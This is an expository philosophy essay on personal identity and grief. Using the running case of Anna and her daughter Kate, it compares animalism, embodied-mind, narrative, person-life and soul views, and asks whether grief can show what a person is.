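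The constitution theorists' answer depends entirely on a distinction between having a property and borrowing it, which several critics have found more obscure than the problem it is meant to solve. Olson also calls it "salesman's hype" when constitution theorists say "we are animals", because they believe that none of us is identical with an animal.

Animalists also have a crowding problem of their own. Anna's head is in the armchair, and it seems to be thinking. So does all of her except her right leg. By the same reasoning as before, Anna is both her head and the whole animal minus a leg, which is impossible. Van Inwagen's solution is that living organisms are the only things with parts. Where we say there is a head, there are particles but no head. There are no armchairs either, so the first premise would need rewording. Olson admits that this will satisfy only people who already accept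 van Inwagen's account of what exists.

Critics have also argued that every human animal occupies the same space as a thinking body that isn't an animal. Olson (2004), in *Animalism and the Corpse Problem*, replies that their argument fails for reasons that don't undermine his own thinking-animal argument. That argument shows at least that a psychological theorist must explain how Anna is related to the animal in her chair, though it doesn't show that the animalist can say how many thinkers are there without difficulty.

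### How long an organism lasts

Olson says you survive as long as your purely animal functions continue, such as metabolism and the capacity to breathe and circulate your blood. Like Locke's oak, an organism isn't a particular lump of matter.

An organism is not a genome either. Anna and her twin, Ruth, share almost all of their DNA, but they are two organisms because they have separate lives. Ruth's lunch doesn't feed Anna, and Ruth's heart keeps beating when Anna's stops. A frozen vial of Anna's blood contains her genome, but no animalist thinks that Anna is in the vial. If gene therapy slowly altered the DNA in all her cells, she would remain the same organism as long as she stayed alive. Animalism therefore doesn't support the hope that Anna lives on in her twin or her daughter.

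Twins raise a question about when an organism begins. Anna and Ruth came from a single embryo that split, and that embryo can't have been both of them, for the same reason that Anna can't be both Lefty and Righty. An animalist can say that neither twin existed before the split. Conjoined twins with two heads on one torso are a harder case for animalism. Jeff McMahan argues that they are two people but only one animal, so at least one of them isn't an animal. To resist this, an animalist must argue that there are two organisms or deny that there are two people, and both positions are hard to defend.

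Animalism handles ordinary pregnancies better than the psychological view does. When parents look at an ultrasound scan of a twelve-week fetus, they usually think they are seeing someone who will be born, learn to speak and grow up. But no adult is psychologically continuous with a twelve-week fetus, so on the psychological view nobody was ever a twelve-week fetus. Animalists agree with the parents, but this doesn't settle the ethics of abortion, because the fact that you were once a fetus doesn't determine how anyone should have treated you then.

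However, most animalists don't call the fetus a person. They think of "person" as a word like "teenager", which applies to something only during part of its existence. Olson holds that human animals usually become persons at about age two, when they can think about themselves in the way Locke described, and that they can lose this ability and still exist.

According to the animalist, Anna in the vegetative state has stopped being a person, much as she once stopped being a chemistry teacher, but she still exists. On this view, she has always been the human being now in the bed, whom Locke distinguished from the person. According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Animalism and Personal Identity* (2021), a human animal on life support is still one of us even if it can never be conscious again.

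Brain death is less clear. In many countries, doctors declare it when the whole brain has permanently stopped working, including the brainstem, which drives breathing and still works in a vegetative patient. A ventilator can keep the heart supplied with oxygen for some time. By Olson's list, the patient has lost the capacity to breathe, but her blood still circulates and her cells still use food. The animalist has to decide whether this is one organism maintaining itself with some help or a collection of organs that a machine keeps going. An animalist who thinks the brainstem holds an organism together will say that Anna has died, while one who is impressed that such a body can still heal wounds may say that she is alive. Neither can say that she has died because her mind is gone, since her mind would also be gone in a vegetative state, which animalists think she would survive.

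Animalists also disagree about corpses. Olson and van Inwagen think that an animal stops existing when it dies, so that strictly speaking there are no dead animals, only remains. David Mackie and Michael Ayers think that an animal continues to exist for as long as its parts keep enough of the organisation that made it fit for life. On their view, unless the car crash was very violent, Anna still exists after it, but she is dead. If Kate says at the undertaker's that she is going in to see her mother, Mackie and Ayers can accept this as literally true.

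### The woman with the empty head

Suppose again that surgeons move Anna's cerebrum into another woman's head, and the woman who wakes up asks for Kate. According to the animalist, Anna is the body the cerebrum was taken from, which may still be breathing. A detached cerebrum is no more an organism than a detached liver is, so the surgeons have moved an organ from one animal to another.

Olson acknowledges that if Anna would go with her cerebrum, and no animal would, then Anna is not an animal, not even one that could later become something else. So animalists have to say that the usual reaction to the story is wrong, or at least less certain than it seems.

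Snowdon tries to weaken the idea that a person goes wherever her brain goes by describing a different operation. Imagine that you have a tumour that will kill you unless surgeons replace your whole brain with a healthy one from a donor. You will lose your memories, your plans and your preferences. It isn't obvious whether you would survive this. Perhaps the operation would save your life, despite these terrible losses, and perhaps it would do so even if the new brain came with the donor's memories. If that is a serious possibility, we can't just assume that the idea is true.

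The example weakens the intuition a little. Much like Williams's second description, it does so by keeping our attention on the patient in the bed and away from the person whose memories the patient wakes up with.

Olson also suggests that we trust the transplant verdict because, in real life, anyone with your memories and character has your body. Psychological continuity is then excellent evidence that someone is you, even if it isn't what makes her you. Parfit objected that someone who thought fingerprints made you who you are could defend that view in the same way, since anyone with your brain nearly always has your fingerprints. When two theories agree about every ordinary case, we have to test them on the cases where they disagree.

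In 2007 Mark Johnston introduced a version of the story that is harder for the animalist. The operation stops halfway, with Anna's cerebrum still conscious on a support machine. Someone is thinking there, apparently about Kate, and by the animalist's account it isn't Anna. If this thinker was in Anna's skull before the operation, there were two thinkers in the armchair after all. If it wasn't, the surgeons have made a new person just by cutting tissue away, and they will destroy that person when they connect the cerebrum to its new body. Parfit quotes Olson as saying that this last consequence "seems absurd".

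### What we are and what we care about

People care about identity for practical reasons. They fear their own pain more than a stranger's, and they hold people responsible for their own actions. In *The Stony Metaphysical Heart of Animalism*, David Shoemaker (2016) asks whether animalism can make sense of these concerns. (A different Shoemaker thinks that organisms have no minds.) Most of them seem to follow psychology. If I look forward to a party, I am imagining the experiences of a future mind, and it is hard to see how a continuing metabolism could be relevant. This makes animalism less plausible if a theory of identity has to fit our practical concerns to be plausible.

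David DeGrazia argues that animalism fits our practical concerns well enough because, in the world as it is, no one's mind continues unless her organism does. We can also worry about what will happen to us in a coma, which a psychological theorist can't easily explain. Shoemaker accepts that no one can be responsible for a theft without a beating heart, but says this doesn't help explain why *this* man is responsible for *that* theft. To explain that, we need to know how the thief's intentions and values relate to this man's.

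Olson's bolder answer is to agree that several of our most important concerns follow psychological continuity, but deny that this tells us what we are. Suppose Anna dies on the operating table, and some days later technicians build a replica of her body and put her preserved cerebrum into it. Olson takes Anna to be dead and the new person to be a duplicate. Her friends would still treat the duplicate as Anna, and if Anna had robbed a bank, we might fairly hold the duplicate responsible. So we can have these attitudes toward someone who has the original person's mind but isn't that person. Perhaps the feeling that Anna goes with her cerebrum is really about whom to care for and blame.

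An opponent can refuse to call the woman a duplicate and say that Anna has come back. Shoemaker also thinks that Olson hasn't shown enough. Parfit's fission case suggests that it doesn't matter whether *only one* future being is continuous with you, but continuity itself might still matter and be the main ingredient of identity.

Shoemaker defends the view by arguing that the concerns don't all follow the same thing. If a brain injury breaks most of the mental links between a woman and her past, we still treat her as her husband's wife, her parents' daughter and the owner of her car. Parents may love a child from early in pregnancy, long before it has a personality, and he thinks this love follows the organism. He even doubts that a queen would calmly transfer her affection from her son's living body to the stranger who now has his cerebrum.

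In another of Shoemaker's examples, someone breaks Johann's wrist. Johann then enters a fugue state, in which he has none of his old memories or values and calls himself Sebastian. The person who broke the wrist now repairs it and leaves it stronger than before. This looks like compensation, although hardly any psychological link connects the man who was hurt with the man who benefits. Shoemaker thinks responsibility for an action depends instead on whether the few values and intentions behind it have lasted, whatever else the person has forgotten. If he is right, every theory of identity fits our concerns badly, and animalism is no worse off than its rivals.

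An animalist can therefore agree that people grieve when the mind is lost, even if the body lives. On this view, Anna is still alive in the bed, but what Kate loved in her has gone. When Kate says that she lost her mother years ago, her words aren't literally true, but she is grieving for something real, the company and recognition that ended with the cardiac arrest. So patterns of grief can't refute animalism by themselves. If families grieve fully before the body dies, we learn what they valued. To conclude anything about what Anna *is*, we would also have to assume that people grieve exactly when the person they love stops existing, and Olson has given us a reason not to assume that.

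Marya Schechtman objects that separating identity from concern makes an ordinary fact hard to explain. A daughter at the bedside of a mother with severe dementia needs no reason to care about her beyond the fact that this is her mother. An animalist can agree that it is her mother but, having separated identity from concern, can't explain why that should matter. The separation could also undermine one of animalism's own best examples. If our reaction to the transplant is about whom we care for, then the parents' reaction to the scan may also be about whom they care for, and not about who was once a fetus.

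### Between the animal and the mind

Several philosophers want to say that Anna goes with her cerebrum in the transplant, but not that a copy of her mind would be her. On McMahan's embodied mind account, she continues to exist as long as the parts of her brain that produce consciousness physically survive and can still produce it at some minimal level. She needn't keep any particular memory or belief.

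Here is how his account compares with the two kinds of animalism and with the psychological view:

| Is this Anna? | An organism that must be alive (Olson) | An organism that can be dead (Mackie) | An embodied mind (McMahan) | Psychological continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetus at twelve weeks | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Patient with advanced dementia | Yes | Yes | Yes, while she can be conscious | Only while enough links remain |
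| Patient in the vegetative state | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Brain-dead body on a ventilator | Disputed | Yes | No | No |
| Intact corpse | No | Yes | No | No |
| Woman who receives her cerebrum | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Replica made of new matter | No | No | No | Only if an unusual cause will do |

Parfit came to hold a similar view. In *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes*, he had been willing to say that we are human beings and that being a person is a phase we go through, like being a child. In 2012, drawing on McMahan, he argued instead that each of us is the part of a human being that does the thinking, not the whole human being.

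He asks us to imagine visiting a friend after an operation. You see your friend's head on the pillow and have a long talk with him. Then a nurse lifts the blanket, and there is no body underneath, only a machine keeping the head alive. You wouldn't conclude that you had been talking to someone else. But a head on a machine doesn't seem to be an animal, so your friend was never an animal.

Parfit uses the same idea to explain why there is no extra thinker in the armchair. An animal digests its food by having a stomach that digests it, and nobody concludes that there are too many digesters. Similarly, the animal in the chair thinks by having a part that thinks, and that part is Anna. Johnston's half-finished operation is not a problem for this view either, because the thinking part exists before the surgeons start and still exists when they finish.

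Taken strictly, though, this view means that Anna weighs about three pounds and that Kate has never seen her. A defender can reply that we use "Anna" loosely for the whole animal, and that this does no harm outside philosophy. Olson objects in *On Parfit's View That We Are Not Human Beings* (2015) that the view has metaphysical problems of its own and contradicts every psychological-continuity account, including Parfit's. A conflict could arise if a machine erased everything in Anna's cerebrum without killing a cell, because the thinking part would still exist without any of Anna's psychology. Parfit can still say that Relation R is what matters, since he never thought that identity was, but Relation R would no longer be what makes Anna the same individual over time.

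"New animalists" agree that Anna is an organism but think that a human organism can go where its psychology goes. On this view, the transplant surgeons cut the animal down to a cerebrum, move it and give it a new body. This preserves both animalism and the usual judgment that Anna goes with her cerebrum. But it also implies that a cerebrum in a dish is a living human animal, and that the breathing body left behind is not the animal that was there before the operation. Parfit thought that anyone who accepted this had in effect accepted the psychological view.

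These positions differ on whether a person survives dementia, which matters for Kate. If Anna needs enough of her old mental links in order to exist, she may be gone before the humming stops. For McMahan, she still exists as long as she can hear the tune, even if she no longer knows where she learned it.

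## The views that a person is a life story, a place among others, or a soul

Anna still hums the song, but she no longer knows that her father used to sing it in the car on the way to the sea. On a narrative view of the person, part of Anna is already lost. Her experiences and plans belong to one life because she connects them in one story, and the song is no longer part of that story.

Marya Schechtman, in *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), points out that a man with amnesia and a confused adolescent can both ask "Who am I?" and mean different things. The man wants to know which past is his, and Schechtman calls this the reidentification question. The adolescent wants to know which of her beliefs and values are really her own. This is the characterization question, and Schechtman complains that philosophers have neglected it in favour of reidentification.

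Philosophers have usually assumed that four practical matters depend on reidentification: whether someone survives, what we can blame him for, whose future he has a selfish reason to care about, and whom we can compensate for an injury. According to Metapsychology's review of *The Constitution of Selves*, Schechtman thinks all four depend instead on which actions and experiences are a person's own, in the sense an adolescent has in mind when he asks who he is. The reviewer contrasts what I do in a fit of rage, or under hypnosis, with what I do when I am myself. Even if everyone agrees that a man did something in a rage, he may fairly say that it wasn't like him.

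### How a story makes a hope somebody's own

Anna hopes that her grandson will finish school, and so does the man next door, who is fond of the boy. Suppose that Anna's parents wanted her to leave school at fifteen, but she refused and then spent thirty years persuading other people's children to stay on. If you asked her why the boy's exams matter so much to her, she would start with her quarrel with her parents. Her hope has a history that the neighbour's lacks. When we counted Anna's mental features to illustrate Parfit's definitions, this hope and a liking for marmalade would each have counted as one. The narrative view can explain why losing the hope would change her much more than losing her liking for marmalade.

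A person's life story also includes the future. *Stories and Selves* (2024) describes how stories let us grasp a series of past events as a whole and give us templates for what to do next. If Anna has promised to help with the boy's university fees, that promise explains why she saves money each month, and it rules out some holidays. On the narrative view, her commitments are therefore part of who she is now, although most of what they concern hasn't happened yet.

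In Schechtman's view, most of a person's life story can stay implicit in how she interprets what happens to her. But she must be able to explain parts of the story when asked, and it must fit the basic facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a man who is convinced he is Napoleon may count being an emperor as part of his identity, in the sense of what he thinks defines him. Schechtman's conditions exclude it from his identity because it doesn't fit the facts.

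However, a life story alone can't determine whether someone still exists. Anna's twin, Ruth, could learn Anna's whole story by heart and would still be Ruth. If we reply that the story has to be the teller's own, we need to know who the teller is before we can apply the test, a problem similar to Butler's objection about memory. The narrative view explains what makes Anna the person she is better than it explains what keeps her in existence.

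### People who tell no story

In *Against Narrativity*, Galen Strawson separates the claim that people normally experience their lives as stories from the claim that they need to do so to live well or be fully persons. He rejects both, offering himself as a counterexample, and cites Schechtman as someone who closely links the two.

Strawson calls people Diachronic if they naturally think of the self they are now as having existed in the distant past and as continuing into the distant future. Episodic people don't think of themselves this way, though they know they are the same human beings who went to school decades ago. Henry James described one of his early books as the work of "quite another person", though he didn't doubt that he had written it. Strawson remembers falling out of a boat and can still picture the water rushing up at him, but he doesn't feel that it happened to the self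 who is now remembering it. He reports "absolutely no sense of my life as a narrative with form".

He doesn't think this cuts him off from his past. A musician's years of practice shape her playing even if she never thinks about them, and he believes moral development can work the same way. He also has some concern for his future, which he places at the low end of the normal range. He describes this concern as visceral, and it doesn't depend on any sense that his present self will be there.

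If Schechtman is right, Strawson lacks something he needs to be fully a person. It is hard to say what, since he thinks Episodic people can be loyal friends and keep their promises.

Mackenzie and Poltera (2010), in *Narrative Integration, Fragmented Selves, and Autonomy*, reply that a narrative theorist needn't expect anyone to think of life as a novel or a quest. They take a self-narrative to be a mostly implicit way of organising experience, which lets someone make sense of her past and project herself into the future through plans and intentions. They illustrate its absence with Elyn Saks's memoir of living with schizophrenia. In her first psychotic episode, moments followed one another at random, her sights, sounds and thoughts no longer fitted together, and she had no steady point of view from which to judge what was happening. Mackenzie and Poltera say that genuinely episodic experience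 is like this. They add that Strawson gives no way of telling a healthy Episodic life from a pathological one, and that his only example of a flourishing Episodic life is his own.

Saks's experience is good evidence that people need to connect one moment with the next, but much weaker evidence that a woman of seventy needs to connect herself with the child she was at ten. Strawson says he can do without that second kind of connection. If "narrative" only means the amount of integration he already has, then he has a narrative, but the narrative view is hard to distinguish from psychological continuity with an emphasis on plans. If it means more than that, he is still a counterexample. Lukić (2024) concludes that Strawson's thesis limits the narrative view but isn't a valid alternative to it, which seems about right.

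Schechtman's conditions exclude Strawson, but they also exclude people for whom exclusion is more dangerous. Plantikow (2008), in *Surviving Personal Identity Theory*, objects that the conditions deny full personhood to many people with psychiatric disabilities. Mackenzie and Poltera also find the conditions too strict. They think Schechtman has blurred the difference between having an identity and having autonomy, which requires much more. Someone in the middle of a psychosis may be unable to run her own life but still have an identity.

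If Anna had always been like Strawson, cheerfully bored by her own past, Kate would have just as much to miss. Kate might even know the story of her mother's life better than Anna did.

### A life lived among other people

A baby has no story to tell about itself, and Anna, now in the nursing home, no longer has one either. Schechtman's *Staying Alive* (2014) proposes a broader account, the person-life view, which covers both stages of life. On this view, to be a person is to live the kind of life characteristic of persons. Such a life involves a body and a mind with certain capacities, the everyday things people do with one another, and the social practices that give each of them a place. These usually go together, but someone can lack some of them and still be living such a life. Anna remains the same person for as long as the same person-life goes on.

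People treat a baby as a person long before it can do what persons do. They name it, dress it, scold it and talk to it about its grandmother. On Schechtman's view, this is an ordinary early stage of a person's life, and dementia is an ordinary, if sad, late one. Her view also answers the question she put to animalists about the daughter at the bedside. Being someone's mother is one of the places that make up a person's life, so Kate needs no further reason to care. The vegetative state is harder to judge, because Anna's mind has gone but the visits, hair-brushing and birthday cards may continue for years.

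Hilde Lindemann gives other people an even larger role. In *Holding and Letting Go* (2014), she describes personhood as a practice with four elements. There must be enough mental activity to make up a personality, the body must express it, other people must recognise what it expresses, and they must respond. Lindemann calls this recognition and response holding someone in personhood, and families do much of it. Her example is her baby sister, who had severe hydrocephalus (a build-up of fluid in the brain) and whom the family treated as one of them.

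Holding also preserves an identity, which for Lindemann is made up of stories that the person and others tell. When Anna can't remember that she taught chemistry, Kate can tell the new nurse, who may then ask Anna about explosions and make her smile. People can also do this badly, for instance by insisting on a version of Anna that she would have hated.

But other people's treatment seems to be neither necessary nor sufficient for someone to go on existing, so Kate may be honouring her mother without keeping her in existence. If Kate were killed on the way to the nursing home and nobody else ever came, Anna would be lonelier, but she would still exist. And families who lay a place at the table for the dead do not keep them in existence. Lindemann's conditions already allow that such treatment is not sufficient, because they require some mental activity. If Anna is in a vegetative state, Kate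 has no personality to respond to, however faithfully she visits.

Kate can do more than honour her mother in two ways. She can help what is left of Anna's mental life to continue, because a person with dementia may manage a song or a joke only when someone starts it for her. And if being a person is partly a social standing, like being a citizen, then others may help to keep Anna a *person* even though they don't keep her in existence. An animalist could accept that, since most animalists think that being a person is only a phase.

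If having a place among others makes someone a person, then people who refuse to give her that place could seemingly stop her from being one. Slaveholders tried to do this to millions of people, and we want to say that they were wrong about the people they enslaved, not that they succeeded. A defender can reply that slaveholders never consistently treated enslaved people as things, because they gave them orders, threatened them and passed laws against teaching them to read, which nobody would do to a mere thing. This is a good reply about the historical case, but it would not help someone whom everybody really did treat as a thing, and she would surely be a person too.

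### The soul, or no criterion at all

The views so far are all accounts of what makes the woman in the nursing home Anna. Defenders of the simple view think that nothing does, or at least nothing more basic than her being Anna. As The Philosophers' Magazine explains, they hold that bodily and psychological continuity can justify believing that someone is the same person, but that being the same person doesn't consist in either.

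Bernard Williams described a case that shows the difference. Charlie loses his memories and acquires accurate apparent memories of Guy Fawkes's life. A psychological theorist who accepts any cause of continuity may say that Fawkes has returned, while an animalist will say that this is still Charlie, with a delusion. On the simple view, there is a fact about who he is, and his body and apparent memories are conflicting evidence about it. Either could be misleading.

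Richard Swinburne argued for such a view in a 1984 book that he wrote with Sydney Shoemaker. In his version of Anna's division, somebody will afterwards torture Lefty and give Righty a fortune. Even if Anna finds out where every cell will go and what each of the two will remember, she still won't know whether to expect agony or money. Swinburne concludes that there is something left to know, which he thinks is where her soul will go. In his view, a living human being is a soul joined to a body, and the soul makes her who she is. Anna could therefore be Lefty even though Righty resembles her just as closely, and Swinburne needs no non-branching rule. Parfit, by contrast, thinks that once Anna knows all about the continuities, there is nothing left to find out.

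Trenton Merricks shows that someone can resist Parfit without bringing in souls. He argued in 1998 that there are no criteria of identity over time, meaning that no informative set of conditions is both necessary and sufficient for Anna to continue. This position, now called anticriterialism, leaves open what Anna is made of, and Merricks himself thinks that we are physical organisms. Lynne Rudder Baker held that a person lasts as long as her first-person perspective does, a view she called "not-so-simple". Critics object that this is circular, because we can't tell whether tomorrow's perspective is Anna's unless we already know whether the person who has it is Anna.

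The view that a person is a soul faces a problem if souls can be swapped without anyone noticing. Suppose that one night in 1990 Anna's soul left and another took over her body, memories and character. If her soul is what made her Anna, her daughter Kate lost her mother that night, never had a chance to grieve, and has loved a stranger ever since. Most people will find it hard to believe that Kate lost anything. A believer in souls can say that God would not permit such a swap, or that a soul carries its own character with it, but we would need some independent reason to accept either. Lucretius made a related point about death, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He says that even if the soul goes on feeling after it leaves the body, this is nothing to us, because we are the union of the two.

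Anticriterialists avoid the swap of souls, but they have trouble explaining how we could have evidence of who someone is. We trust smoke as a sign of fire because we have often seen both, but nobody has ever seen a person's identity separately from her body, memories and character and checked that they go together. Swinburne's answer is roughly that we should trust what people seem to remember unless we have a reason not to, and that the simplest explanation of a woman with Anna's body and memories is that she is Anna. This works well enough in everyday cases but helps much less with a person who has Anna's memories and a new body.

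On the simple view, a replica of Anna could be right in every detail and still be somebody else. It might also be Anna, either because her soul has moved to it or simply as a brute fact. A better scanner wouldn't settle the matter, because it could only make the replica more like her. If the machine made two replicas, at most one of them could be Anna, and neither could find out whether it was her by searching its memory. There would be a right answer to whether a replica was Anna, but Kate would have no way to find it.

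### What philosophers chose in 2020

PhilPapers, which runs an online index of philosophy, invited 7,685 philosophers to take a survey in the autumn of 2020, and 1,785 of them did, or 23%. Here are the answers to three questions from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, counting everyone who accepted a view or leaned towards it:

| Question | Answers | Other | Number who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal identity | Psychological view 43.7%, biological view 19.1%, further-fact view 14.9% | 31.6% | 1,615 |
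| Teletransporter that uses new matter | Survival 35.2%, death 40.1% | 25.5% | 1,575 |
| Mind uploading, where a digital emulation replaces the brain | Survival 27.5%, death 54.2% | 18.8% | 1,016 |

The rows add up to more than 100% because people could choose several answers, and PhilPapers also counts those people under "Other". A further-fact view holds that identity is something beyond physical and psychological continuity, so it covers both Swinburne's view and Merricks's. The survey did not list the narrative and relational views as separate answers. Fewer people answered the uploading question because PhilPapers required only a sixth of those surveyed to answer it and made it optional for the rest.

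The psychological view got the most support in the survey, but not a majority. It could still be the majority view among philosophers who have written on the subject, since most respondents have not. About 705 people favoured it, and only about 555 thought that the teletransporter's passenger survives. At least 150 supporters of the psychological view therefore didn't choose survival, though a few may have skipped the question. Some of them presumably hold the narrow version of the view, which requires the mind to continue in its own brain.

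The figures are a reason not to treat any of these theories as settled, and in particular not to assume that experts think a copied mind is a surviving person. They don't show which theory is true, or even how bad the people who chose "death" think this death would be. A follower of Parfit could choose "death" and still step into the machine without much regret. The teletransporter is also an imaginary case, and according to *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments*, many philosophers have come to distrust such cases, largely because experiments seem to show that people judge them inconsistently, perhaps because of cognitive bias. If bias is the explanation, asking more philosophers won't help, because they may all be making the same mistake.

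## What grief is about, and what it can show about persons

Philosophers disagree about what Anna is, but perhaps the people who lose her can help answer the question. Her daughter Kate has no theory of personal identity, but she knows whom she misses and when she began to miss her. Whether this is evidence of what Anna was depends on what Kate's grief is about.

Philosophers call the thing an emotion is about its object. In *Emotions as Judgments of Value and Importance*, Nussbaum says that fear without an object would only be trembling, whereas the wind can strike something without being about it. She adds that the object is the thing as the frightened or grieving person sees it. The person can therefore be wrong about it, and it may no longer exist or may never have existed. If the police mistakenly tell Kate that her mother, Anna, has died in a crash, Kate's grief that night is real even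 though Anna is fine.

### A judgement that someone central is gone

Martha Nussbaum's mother died in April 1992. In *Upheavals of Thought*, Nussbaum argues that her grief was itself a judgement, roughly that someone enormously valuable and important in her life was dead. She says this sort of judgement hurts as grief does because it concerns the person's own flourishing. Nussbaum loved her mother for her mother's own sake, but she grieved for her rather than for any other wonderful mother because this one was hers.

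One might object that a woman can grieve for a violent partner while sincerely saying that he was worth nothing to her. According to Metapsychology's review of *Upheavals of Thought*, Nussbaum deals well with this kind of case. Her general answer is that people hold contradictory beliefs, especially when they formed one of them early. As a child, Nussbaum came to believe that the US Supreme Court was in California, and after knowing better for some forty-five years, she still caught herself relying on that belief to guess how far colleagues would have to travel. The woman may likewise still believe, against her better judgement, that her life depends on this man.

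After the crash, Kate judges that Anna is dead, and she is right. If Anna is in the vegetative state, it is less clear what Kate is judging. Nussbaum also says that in her grief she saw her mother as "irrevocably cut off from me". Kate can believe that about Anna from the day of the cardiac arrest without believing that Anna is dead or taking any view on whether she still exists, so an animalist could believe it too.

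### A relationship that can't go on as it was

Michael Cholbi says in *Grieving Our Way Back to Meaningfulness* that we grieve the deaths of people in whom we have invested our practical identity. Christine Korsgaard uses "practical identity" to mean a description under which someone values herself and finds her actions worth doing. Being a psychiatrist or Ella's friend can be part of a practical identity, and most such descriptions involve other people. Cholbi's account explains how people can grieve for a political leader they never met.

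Cholbi works out what grief is about by ruling out other candidates. It can't be what the dead person has lost, because people who believe their dead are in heaven, enjoying the greatest benefit there is, still grieve. Nor can it be the harm to the mourner, because people grieve for abusive spouses and neglectful parents. Seneca argued that someone who loses a friend should get another, as he would replace a lost cloak. Cholbi answers that something is still missing even if the new friend is just as good.

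That suggests we grieve for the relationship, but the relationship can continue after a death, since many people go on talking to their dead and honouring their wishes. Cholbi concludes that we grieve for the relationship as it was. Kate can still ask herself what Anna would have said, but they can't make plans together, and Kate can't apologise for what she said at Christmas. In his book *Grief*, Cholbi argues that this upheaval is also a chance to learn who we are.

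Cholbi's account fits the car crash well. Kate's relationship with Anna could not continue as it was after the cardiac arrest, so everything Cholbi calls the object of grief is already present while Anna is in the vegetative state. But he also says that grief is a response to a death. If Anna died when her mental life ended, Kate is grieving by his definition. If Anna is a living organism, Kate is going through something else that has the same object. We have to know whether Anna is dead before we can apply the definition, so it can't help us find out.

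Kate may also be grieving for more than the relationship. Suppose that a year after the crash she learns that the police identified the wrong body, and that Anna is alive in Argentina and never wants to see her again. The relationship is ruined and Kate may be furious, but most daughters would still be enormously relieved. Cholbi can say that we care what happens to the people we love, and that Kate cares this much only because she is Anna's daughter. Both points are true, but Kate is relieved that Anna is alive, so part of her grief must have been about Anna herself.

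### Possibilities that have closed

Matthew Ratcliffe wrote *Grief Worlds*, a study of what it is like to grieve. In an interview of the same title in The MIT Press Reader, he says that grief is about a loss of possibilities, and that when we call it grief over a death or a relationship, we are describing part of that loss. The possibilities may belong to the mourner, the dead person or both. Kate could have asked Anna about her job, Anna could have gone back to Lisbon, and the two of them could have watched the boy finish school.

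Ratcliffe came to this view partly by chance. A support group for involuntarily childless women heard about a bereavement survey that he and his colleagues ran in 2020 and 2021. Ratcliffe and Richardson (2023) report in *Grief over Non-Death Losses* that 29 of the 265 replies were about childlessness. Some of these women had also had miscarriages or failed fertility treatment, but they said their grief was mainly over not having children. One of them wrote, "This is the death of a future life."

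Ratcliffe and Richardson distinguish this grief from disappointment, even though the women never had what they say they lost. Failing to win a large research grant can make an academic miserable for months but rarely causes grief. Ratcliffe and Richardson say the women had already built their lives around becoming mothers, so when that future was no longer possible, they also lost part of who they were.

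Another of Ratcliffe's arguments applies to ordinary bereavement. A baby grows into a young adult who has hardly anything in common with the baby, and her parents' relationship with her changes just as much. If grief were simply about things that have gone, parents would grieve for the baby, but most don't.

This is a problem for anyone who thinks that grief depends on psychological connectedness, because at twenty-one the daughter has almost no direct mental links with the baby. A psychological theorist can reply that an overlapping chain of links runs through most of her childhood, so continuity has held. But a similar chain holds from day to day in the early years of dementia, and families still grieve. The two cases may differ in the direction of the change, since growing up realises many of a child's possibilities, while dementia closes off an adult's. People who read about Phineas the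 railway worker were also more inclined to call him a different person when he changed for the worse.

The account gives plausible results when applied to Kate. The crash and the vegetative state both close off nearly all possibilities at once, while dementia closes them off one at a time. The chatbot reopens a few in an odd form, since Kate can ask about her job again, but Anna will never go back to Lisbon.

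### Grief where there was hardly a mind

Suppose Kate lost a pregnancy at twelve weeks, and her friend's son died the day after he was born. The fetus had no mental life. The newborn could feel hunger and warmth, but he had no plans, hardly any beliefs and almost no memories. If losing a person means losing a continuing mind, Kate lost nobody and her friend lost very little. Yet people in both situations can be devastated.

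The usual reply is that they mourn the expected future. *A Pregnant Pause* notes that people commonly think pregnancy gets its meaning from the coming birth and the expected child's future. Cholbi similarly says that we invest our identities in future children "by virtue of hope". The reply also fits the range of reactions to miscarriage. According to The Fuller Project, some people feel that they have lost a child, while others feel sadness without grief, or ambivalence, or relief. If people were grieving simply for an organism, we would expect less variation, because the physical event may be much the same. But the variation doesn't show that nobody died, since people also feel relief when a cruel father dies.

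This reply weakens the mind-based claim, which was that Kate's friend lost a particular mind. On this reply, she lost only a future in which there would have been one. She also mourns her son's future in particular. If she later has a healthy daughter with as much ahead of her as he had, she will still miss him. But if psychological continuity makes someone the same individual, and none would have linked the newborn to a later schoolboy, then the schoolboy's life would not have been the newborn's. It is hard to see how the parents could then be mourning the newborn's future.

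An animalist can easily explain this, because the same organism would have grown up and gone to school. McMahan's embodied mind account allows much the same explanation for the newborn, whose brain could already produce consciousness, but not for the fetus. This doesn't show that animalism is true, because the childless women in the survey grieved even though there had never been an organism. One wrote of a person "loved in advance but was never there". If grief can be that intense when nobody ever existed, it isn't reliable evidence of who exists.

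### The argument from grief to identity

The thought that grief shows us what a person is can now be set out as an argument:

1. When we grieve for someone, we grieve because that person is gone.
2. Grief comes with the loss of the mind, even if the body lives on.
3. The survival of the genes or the body doesn't relieve it.
4. So the person goes when the mind goes, whatever happens to the genes and the body.
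5. So the person is the mind.

The first premise is ambiguous, because "gone" can mean that someone no longer exists or that we no longer have her. Ratcliffe and Richardson count the end of a relationship and a close relative's move overseas as personal losses. Nussbaum writes of grief for someone who "has left or died". A woman whose husband comes back from a war sullen and violent may grieve for the gentle man she married without believing that a different man came back. Cholbi's believers are the clearest case, because they grieve for someone they are sure still exists and is happy.

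A defender could restrict the premise to the part of grief that is about someone's no longer existing. Kate's relief at the news from Argentina suggests that there is such a part. The second premise then has to be about that part too, so observing that Kate cries at the bedside isn't enough. We would have to find out whether she thinks anyone is left in the bed whose life could go well or badly.

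The timing in the second premise is also less informative than it looks. Grief can begin before a loss. Kate may cry in the car on the day of the diagnosis while Anna is making jokes about it. Grief can also lag long behind a loss. Ratcliffe describes mourners who know that someone is dead and still expect them to walk through the door at any moment. We therefore can't infer when Kate lost Anna from the date on which she starts to grieve, and the same limit applies to the evidence on pre-death grief.

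The third premise combines two claims about survival, one about genes and one about the body. The first may well be true, but it counts against almost no one's view, since animalists agree that Ruth is a different organism from Anna. The second matters more, but animalists can accept it too, because Kate can be sure that the patient in the bed is her mother and still find no comfort in that.

Even if all the premises were true, the last step would not follow. A fire goes out when the oxygen runs out, but a fire isn't oxygen. Likewise, a person might need a mind to exist but not be a mind. The person might instead be a brain that can produce consciousness, or a soul that leaves when the brain fails. Mourners can also be wrong about who still exists, as Kate was when the police told her about the crash.

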